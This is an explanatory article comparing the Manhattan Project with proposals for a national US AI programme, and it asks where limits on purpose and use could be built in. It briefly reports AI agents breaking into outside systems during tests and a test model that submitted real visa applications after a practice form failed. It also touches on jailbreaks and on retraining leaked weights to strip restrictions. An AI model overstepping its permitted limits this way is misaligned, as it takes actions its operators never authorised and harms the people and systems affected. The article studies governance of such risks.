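# Can a Manhattan Project for AI have limits on its purpose and use built in?

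## What are a Manhattan Project for AI and designed-in limits?

A "Manhattan Project for AI" is a proposed national programme, usually American, to develop very capable artificial intelligence much as the United States developed the atomic bomb in the Second World War, under state direction, at great expense and in a hurry. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A designed-in limit is a restriction on a technology's purpose or use that is set during its development. Building such limits into the programme is awkward because the government that would pay for it is also the body most likely to want to use the result without restrictions.

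### The Manhattan Project

The bomb programme began out of fear of a German one. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, and physicists soon saw that the splitting might spread in a chain reaction and release huge amounts of energy. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes how the refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, but not much happened for three years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending in that period at $15 million, less than a hundredth of spending over the next three years. The German programme never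 came close to a bomb, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944.

On 13 August 1942 the US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York. In September the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched the uranium for the bombs, and others at Hanford, Washington, made the plutonium. Companies built and ran these plants. DuPont was responsible for the plutonium, while Stone & Webster built one of the uranium plants and Tennessee Eastman operated it.

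Most of the Manhattan Project's workers and spending were outside Los Alamos, the physicists' desert laboratory that people usually picture. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos. Turnover was so high that he estimates about half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war. By Ord's breakdown, Oak Ridge received 60 per cent of the money and Los Alamos 4 per cent.

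Estimates of the total cost differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service study, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both put peak annual spending at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. That was a lot for one weapon, though Ord points out that the project's total cost would have paid for only nine days of the American war.

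To keep the project secret, Groves's staff told workers only what they needed for their own jobs and, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, forbade them to discuss those jobs with anyone but designated supervisors. Many first learned what they had been making when they heard the radio news about Hiroshima. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer insisted that scientists there needed to talk to one another. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how he and Groves compromised by opening the laboratory's weekly colloquium to scientists but not technicians.

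Information still leaked from the compartments. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that investigators pursued more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorized people. Most of these were careless talk, but two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union, each unaware of the other. Secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding with almost no idea what it was for.

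In July 1945 the project's scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within days. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the project, but Germany had already surrendered in May. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, and a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, according to the National Park Service.

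### What makes it a model

People have invoked the Manhattan Project for many causes besides AI. Stine wrote her study because some policymakers wanted a similar effort on energy. She asked why the bomb programme and Apollo had reached their goals when the energy research of the 1970s had done less well. Part of the reason was money, she concluded, but in both successful programmes the government had also turned a threat into a single concrete task and was itself the customer. Energy research had conflicting goals (secure supply, low prices and a clean environment), and its products had to sell in a market.

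Six features stand out from her comparison and from how Groves ran the Manhattan Project: one goal, one sponsor, concentrated money and talent, urgency, secrecy, and industry under state direction. The sponsor pays for the programme and controls its results.

The construction of the electromagnetic uranium plant shows several of these features. In January 1943, Groves told the contractors that their first unit of 96 tanks had to be running by July, although nobody had settled the design of the tanks. He and his advisers had also decided to skip building a pilot plant. The contractors missed the deadline and the first units broke down repeatedly, but the Army kept paying and ordered more of them. A commercial company could hardly have continued this way, and a government department answering to an informed legislature might have struggled to.

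The Manhattan Project's secrecy meant that most of the people who might have insisted on restrictions did not know there was anything to restrict. Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's managers make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. The Federation of American Scientists regards the project as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress.

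Proposals for AI borrow only some of these features. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project as one that the US government starts, that pools the computing power private companies now hold separately, and that invests a share of GDP like that of the bomb or Apollo programmes at their peaks. The bomb programme peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in the American economy of 2025. They leave open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms.

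*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a case that goes further in the same direction, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. A centralised project is a single national or international programme that takes over frontier development from competing companies.

A "Manhattan Project for AI" can mean anything from a large purchasing programme to something near nationalisation. While companies still own the technology, they can refuse to sell it unless the government accepts their conditions. A fully centralised project has no outside supplier that could refuse, so any limit has to come from the state's own rules or from the people it employs.

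### How developers train and deploy a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. To train the model, engineers start with random weights and have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch, software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This first stage produces a model that contains a great deal of information but mostly continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers and on scores for the model's own attempts, makes it follow instructions. At this stage developers can also train it to decline certain requests. They then test the model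 and deploy it, often to their own staff first. Most customers never hold the weights but send requests to servers, where the developer can add standing instructions, run a classifier (a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks forbidden kinds) and cut off customers who break the rules. Some developers publish the weights instead, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model and fine-tune it again without the developer being able to see what they do.

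Training a frontier AI model takes computing and electricity on an industrial scale. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that an American national project could, by the end of 2027, carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. They estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, which cost almost nothing to copy compared with producing them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a thief could take the weights, or insiders could misuse the model, before any public release. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the model's restrictions through further training.

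### Where a limit can sit

Designed-in limits come in two kinds. A purpose limit restricts what a programme or technology is for, such as a rule that a project may build bombs only to deter a German bomb. A use limit restricts what may be done with the finished product, by whom and on whose authority, such as a rule that only a head of government may order a launch. A programme can have either without the other. An AI project chartered for defence has a purpose limit, but that limit doesn't determine whether the model may select targets without human approval.

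Both kinds have to be lodged somewhere, and the choice of place largely settles who can remove them.

| Where the limit sits | Nuclear example | AI example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme's charter | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge of the atomic programme | A board with legal power to forbid the training of a new model, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes | Whoever has authority to amend the charter |
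| Contracts and law | The Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against others without the other's consent | A usage policy (the developer's rules on what customers may do) written into a sale to a government agency | The parties, by agreeing new terms; a legislature, by changing the law |
| Custody of the product | The transfer of the bomb programme from the Army to the civilian commission in January 1947 | A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells only access | Whoever can compel a handover, or steal the product |
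| The product itself | The permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without authorisation from above | A model trained to refuse certain requests | Whoever holds the product and has the skill to alter it |

Of the four nuclear examples, only the Quebec Agreement predates Hiroshima. The Act of 1946 and the change of custody restrained the project's successor, and the coded locks arrived in the 1960s. These three still count as designed-in limits, but on later programmes and weapons. With any such example, it helps to ask what was being built when the limit was set, since a lock on a 1965 warhead is no evidence that the builders of 1943 could have had one.

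The places where limits can be built in also differ in how much they depend on people's continued willingness to enforce them. A clause in a charter or contract takes effect only if an official, a court or a supplier learns of a breach and invokes it. Custody works as long as the custodian can refuse and enforce the refusal. A lock or a trained refusal can work with nobody watching, but a holder with enough time and expertise can get past it. Designers can combine these limits, for instance by keeping a restricted model on guarded servers so that nobody gets the chance to retrain it.

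### Starting with limits and keeping them

Debate about limits on a large state programme tends to treat two questions as one. The easier question is whether a programme can start with limits. A purpose clause in its founding law or a list of forbidden uses in a contract would be enough. The harder question is whether the limits would stay in place even if the programme succeeded, faced rivals, or had a sponsor that wanted to drop them.

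Before the product exists, the sponsor needs the builders, who can attach conditions to their help. Once it works, the sponsor needs them less, and a rule against a hypothetical use becomes a rule against one that is available and perhaps very useful. Rivalry discourages restraint because the sponsor may believe, rightly or wrongly, that competitors aren't spending time on the same safeguards. The Americans, for example, raced a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. The sponsor's own wish is probably the hardest of these pressures to withstand, since the sponsor is often also the enforcer. A legislature that gives a board its veto can take it back, and a ministry that signs a restrictive contract can decline to renew it and look for a more accommodating supplier.

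Someone who points to a carefully drafted charter and someone who points to a promise that a government later abandoned may therefore both be right, since they are answering different questions. Evidence on the stronger question is much harder to find. A limit can last for years simply because nobody with power has wanted to cross it, which tells us little about whether it would hold if someone did. The informative cases are those in which a sponsor wanted something that a limit forbade.

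## Who has called for such a programme, and what has been set up?

Since 2023, a software executive, a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and a cabinet secretary have each called for, or predicted, an American AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Only the executive and the researcher discussed restraints on it in much detail. The government has since launched a research programme at the Department of Energy, agreed voluntary safety commitments with six companies and appointed a temporary task force. Private companies still develop and own the frontier models.

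### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a July 2023 New York Times essay, he argued that Silicon Valley engineers should help build AI weapons because America's adversaries would not stop to debate whether to build theirs. He also wanted barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to electricity grids, military networks or air traffic control, and human operators to stay in charge of the machines. These are use limits of a kind, but they restrain the software, so a government could still turn it on a new target.

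Karp went further in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska. The book urges the United States and its allies to start a new Manhattan Project that would give them exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI, including targeting systems and drone swarms. The programme's purpose would be to develop weapons, and it would exclude only adversaries. Palantir would be an obvious contractor.

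Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave a technology so important to the military to start-ups with poor security. The companies might join through defence contracts or a joint venture with the government and the large cloud-computing firms, so the government would not need to seize them. A few hundred leading researchers would then move to a secure site.

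Aschenbrenner was forecasting a government project, but he also thought it the safest of the available options. To restrain it at home, he relied on existing institutions, chiefly a military chain of command and constitutional checks and balances. Abroad, he suggested two arrangements borrowed from nuclear history. A close group of democracies would develop the technology together under terms modelled on the Quebec Agreement, including its rule of mutual consent. A wider group of countries would share the peaceful benefits, and in return would give up their own projects and accept restrictions on military applications. The consent rule is the only limit in these proposals that would let anyone outside the American government veto something it wanted to do.

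The most official call came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build to succeed.

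The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies normally depend on money that Congress votes each year, so multiyear contracts would let them promise companies steady business. The commission also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest level in the system that sets which orders manufacturers must fill first. A supplier of chips or transformers would then have to serve the programme ahead of its other customers.

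The commissioners recommended that the government acquire AGI before a competitor did, but they did not say what the government would do with it and proposed no limits on its use. Long contracts could include such limits, since the companies would have bargaining power when they signed. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Karp.

Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, said at Oak Ridge in February 2025, soon after taking office, that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and had to win this race as it had won the last. His department runs the national laboratories that descend from the bomb programme, so he had more power to act on the idea than the others who had called for it. In November 2025 the president issued an order for him to carry out.

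### The Genesis Mission order

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* on 24 November 2025. The order launches a "Genesis Mission" to speed up scientific research with AI, and describes the effort required as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its first section lists five purposes, which do not include AGI: faster discovery, stronger national security, energy dominance, a more productive workforce and a better return on public research money.

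Under section 2, the Secretary of Energy carries out the Mission, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it across the government. Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge of running it day to day.

Section 3 sets up the programme's main component, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform will connect secure cloud services and the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, which the administration calls the largest such collection in the world. The department will use these resources to build foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences. It will also build AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to test hypotheses and automate research. The platform will include robotic laboratories and production tools, so that an AI system could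 propose an experiment, run it and learn from the result.

The order gave Wright a series of deadlines, which fall on these dates if counted from the day of signing:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the Mission |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networks that the government and its industry partners could supply |
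| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from universities, companies and other agencies |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review which laboratories and production facilities could run experiments under AI direction |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president, and again every year |

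The challenges are in areas including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Wright is to revise the list each year to suit new national needs and the administration's priorities.

Section 5, on outside partners, requires Wright to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, settle who owns and may license inventions (including those from AI-directed experiments), and vet everyone who wants access. Partners outside the government must follow its rules on classified information, privacy, cybersecurity and exports. Since then, research teams have usually kept ownership of their inventions and the government has received rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, an account of a talk Gil gave in Chicago.

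These restrictions all cover who may enter the platform and what they may take out of it. The order does not restrict what the government itself may do with the models, beyond the general requirement to obey the law. The stated purposes also limit uses only weakly, since a federal agency could fit almost any project under national security or productivity. The Department of Energy already included weapons work at the launch, announcing in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that it would use AI to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and to develop materials for defence.

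The annual reports to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, its users, research results, partnerships and any further powers the department needs, but the order does not require them to cover misuse. Under Section 7, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but this one means an outsider could not sue to enforce a use limit even if a president wrote one into the order. A later president could also remove the limit by signing a new order.

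### Genesis after a year

The order committed no funding and left agencies to find money in their own budgets or ask Congress for it (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). About 15 federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is a lot for a science programme but little for a Manhattan Project, since even if it were all spent in a single year, the $7.5 billion would be only about 6 per cent of Berg and Ho's $122 billion.

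Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reported, and a Senate committee's draft in November 2026 included at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department was running on the previous year's budget under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than winning Congress over, which he was trying to do through briefings and demonstrations for members of both parties. He also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

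Groves never had to do any of this, because congressional leaders funded him while knowing almost nothing about the project. Gil's dependence on an informed Congress slows him down, but it also means legislators could set limits by attaching conditions on use to the funding.

Gil said in Chicago that research teams had submitted more than 5,000 proposals. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) named nearly 300 winners in July, across all 50 states. A further 18 awards in October brought the first year's total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The awards cover energy, physics, biology, health, space and national security. MeriTalk reported that Gil and the laboratory directors who joined him on stage declined to name a single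 achievement by which to judge the programme. The broadest aim the department set at the launch is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

Most of the frontier developers are involved. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A wider consortium had about 40 members in July 2026 and about 70 by November. Much of what the companies contribute is access to things they still own, so a developer that donates access to its model can keep its restrictions in place.

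Foreign partners have a smaller role. Under the order, Kratsios is to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally, and in Chicago Gil spoke of sharing tools with collaborators around the world. A foreign laboratory would have to be vetted before taking part and, unlike Britain during the war, would have no say over what the United States did with the results.

### The White House accord

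Genesis applies AI to science. The administration has dealt separately with the companies that build frontier models, and those dealings became more urgent in the summer of 2026 after several developers' AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary.

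Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but Trump uses it in place of "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered the executive branch to do the same wherever the law allows. For now, the statutory definition of AI applies to the new term, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, and Kratsios had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models and does not commit its signatories to building anything beyond them.

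Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor.

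The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until then, a company that dropped an auditor would not break any law, though it would break a promise that Trump has called "morally binding".

The accord's built-in limits cover one kind of danger fairly well on paper. The companies undertake that their technology will behave "as intended", and the four layers exist to catch it when it doesn't. But a model that sorted intercepted messages or picked targets on an agency's orders would be behaving as intended. The accord has no rule about which intentions are acceptable, for companies or for the government, so it doesn't help a company refuse an order from the US government.

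### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed its four leaders: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to the Hindustan Times, while former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

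The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day period, which would end in mid-February 2027. Accounts differ slightly on what the deadline is for. The Hindustan Times described it as the date for a report to Trump covering the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which drew on a White House summary, described the 120 days as how long the group itself is to exist. Both may be true, in which case the Force would dissolve when it reports and could not enforce its recommendations.

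Its leaders divided the work. Michael handles incident reporting, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on implementing the accord. The president's council of science advisers will write a study of risks, led by Sacks. It will cover cybersecurity, dangerous biology and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

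Their first case came a few days before the meeting, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website between May and August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The Force's leaders responded that AI companies must report such incidents at once and that they would not tolerate delay. Clayton later told a television interviewer that developers are responsible for what their products do and that the government should be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026).

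There is not yet a specific rule to enforce. Clayton has pointed to the FTC and the Justice Department, which can use existing law against companies that do harm. The Force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether to make reporting compulsory, which MeriTalk described as still under consideration in mid-October. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority.

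The most concrete government document since then is a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published it the day after the Force's meeting. The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what an agent did, find the cause and strengthen the controls before switching the system back on. Developers can also report near-misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, welcomed the guidance for giving companies and officials a common vocabulary, though he noted that candid reports could become evidence against the companies that write them.

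The central term in that vocabulary is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions, without being instructed to, that defeat the limits its operator has set. An event does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving or if the operator gave the order. Like the accord, the guidance therefore protects the operator's limits from the machine but leaves the operator free to choose other limits.

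Two details of these arrangements affect who would notice if the government overstepped. Michael, whose department is a customer for frontier models, is designing the channel through which companies will warn the government of breaches and of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The small federal centre that tests frontier models has also become less independent of the White House. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. A testing body that answers to the president is badly placed to tell the public that the president's programme has exceeded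 its limits, though some observers thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

### Nationalisation and the new Congress

Others want the state to take over the AI companies altogether. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the writer Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave "in the hands of oligarchs". He criticised Anthropic's position that regulators should block models capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which he read as permission to harm up to 50. Milder proposals would leave the companies in private hands. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cited as a precedent the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that has run dams and power stations in the American South since the 1930s. Kim reported proposals for public management of computing,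 power and data, and for "golden shares" that would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at stake.

Adam Thierer objected in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces such demands, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. He rejected government control as well as ownership.

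Ackerman's argument starts from distrust of the companies and Aschenbrenner's from fear of China, but full nationalisation would give both men much the same structure, a centralised project with no supplier left to object. Anyone who wants nationalisation as a way of restraining AI therefore still has to explain what would restrain the state. A golden share changes the balance of power less, because the state can stop a company but the company can still refuse the state.

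The elections of November 2026 made AI legislation more likely, but passing it will still be hard. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin thought measures that both parties already like had better prospects, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress. Whistleblower protection would also matter to a state programme if it covered the people working on it.

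### How much of the Manhattan Project model exists

By late November 2026 the United States had the name and urgent language of a Manhattan Project for AI, but only a modest amount of the organisation. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and this one is a loose description of what exists.

Genesis resembles the bomb programme most in its leadership and partners. One department directs it, using laboratories that the wartime project founded or inspired, and it involves universities and large companies. But it has 297 projects, whereas Groves had a single weapon to deliver, so it is closer to the energy research that Stine found had struggled with conflicting goals. The order set tight deadlines, yet Gil calls the Mission "a decade-long endeavor". Its funding is small and visible to Congress. Some parts are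 classified, but the general approach is fairly open. Around the time of the launch, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued in the journal *Science* that results obtained with AI should come with data and code that the public can examine.

The accord and the Force resemble the Manhattan Project even less. They fund no development and set no technical goal. The six companies compete with one another, raise their own money and signed voluntarily. Groves told his contractors what to build and when to have it running, whereas Clayton can so far only ask the AI companies for information and threaten them with existing laws. The commission's plan, with its long contracts and first claim on supplies, would have moved industry much closer to Groves's system.

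Genesis lacks some of the features that made the wartime programme so hard to restrain, above all its secrecy and nearly unconditional funding. Legislators, suppliers and the public know far more about Genesis than their counterparts knew about the bomb in 1943, and could still attach conditions to it. So far officials have set rules for access to the platform and for machines that act without instructions, but have left the government's own use of AI to general law. Firmer limits on that use would have to come from Congress or from the companies that own the models, and the Pentagon has already clashed with Anthropic over the company's conditions.

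## How far does AI development resemble the bomb programme?

AI development differs from the bomb programme mainly in who owns the work and what it produces. Private companies pay for frontier models and sell them to the public, and the same model can write a school essay, look for flaws in software or sort intelligence reports. Some of these differences make limits easier to build in, while others make them harder to state or keep.

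### What the bomb's history can teach

Ord makes the most careful case for learning from the bomb. All five major powers in the Second World War worked on one, so historians can compare where each fell behind. German scientists, for example, measured graphite wrongly and decided it was no use for slowing the neutrons in a reactor. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them. The Germans never learned of the error and had to rely on heavy water, which was much harder to get. A secret AI project could likewise go on trusting a faulty safeguard because nobody outside could check it.

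Ord compares the history of the bomb programme to "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map, and lists several ways AI development differs. The world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do much of the work. He therefore hoped that AI would escape the arms race that drove the bomb. He wrote this in November 2022, before the calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI, and officials have since begun to describe AI development as a race.

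People who want to repeat the project's success disagree about which part of it to copy. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses the Army's role in building and guarding the sites where scientists worked. According to The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), the real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and China has learned them better than the United States.

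Ord's evidence gives both views some support. Scientific work took only 8 per cent of the budget, but no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war. The United States had so many partly because its universities were well funded and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. Even so, the American programme drifted until the government committed to it in 1942. The scarcity of talent also gives the builders more leverage when they ask for limits.

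The nuclear age also produced methods for restraining technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts how American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing the risks of powerful technical systems during the arms race with the Soviet Union. It argues that people now use a supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning those frameworks. The bomb can also serve as a precedent for setting risk thresholds while a rival is close behind, not only for hurrying.

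### Who owns and pays for the work

Mint's October 2026 column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because of their ownership. The US government started the bomb programme, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards. Private companies started AI development, and they fund it and carry it out without government oversight.

The contrast is broadly right, but it flatters the officials of the 1940s. Scientists had to talk the government into starting, and Ord recounts that Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American effort, filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The column also understates what the government does now. The executive branch has been reviewing proposed model releases since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*

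In *Against historic normalization*, a post quoting his Financial Times column from the day before, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that "political economy" separates the present from the Manhattan Project. In the column, he describes the wartime project as a model of state industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded university research. By contrast, he writes, the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, but the race to AGI has since tied AI to Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic ask for slower development, people suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their market position.

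Tooze also thinks the analogy is too comforting, because it recalls brilliant people working for victory over fascism and makes AI sound urgent but in responsible hands. He acknowledges that nuclear weapons involved commercial interests too. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep paying.

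The companies that could insist on conditions when selling AI to the government also have investors to satisfy. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas halting AI development might. Pressure from investors makes it much harder for a company to limit the pace of development than to rule out particular uses. A company that stops training new models may lose its business, while one that won't let its model control autonomous weapons loses some contracts.

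Gibbons compares command of nuclear weapons with ownership of AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She finds the analogy useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, but it breaks down when that person acts badly. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Company executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors, so she wants binding regulation of every developer.

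Under a centralised project, the president would decide how the technology is used, instead of the executives in her comparison. Voters would gain some control over it, but the president would also command the agencies that wanted it. A possible remedy is to require more than one person to agree to its use, as some other nuclear-armed countries do for a launch. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a nuclear first strike.

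### The scale of spending

AI companies already spend far more than the bomb programme did, even allowing for the growth of the economy. Ord puts the programme's total cost at about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, with 51 per cent of the money spent in 1944. Berg and Ho equate its peak share of 0.4 per cent with $122 billion, which implies an American economy of about $30.5 trillion. By the spring of 2026, four companies had announced plans for a combined $725 billion of capital spending that year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

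| Programme | Cost | Share of one year's US GDP | Same share of a $30.5 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme in its peak year, 1944 | $0.93 billion (51% of $1.83 billion) | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Whole bomb programme to August 1945 | $1.83 billion | 0.75% | $229 billion |
| Apollo-sized AI project, each year (July 2025 estimate) | $244 billion | 0.8% | $244 billion |
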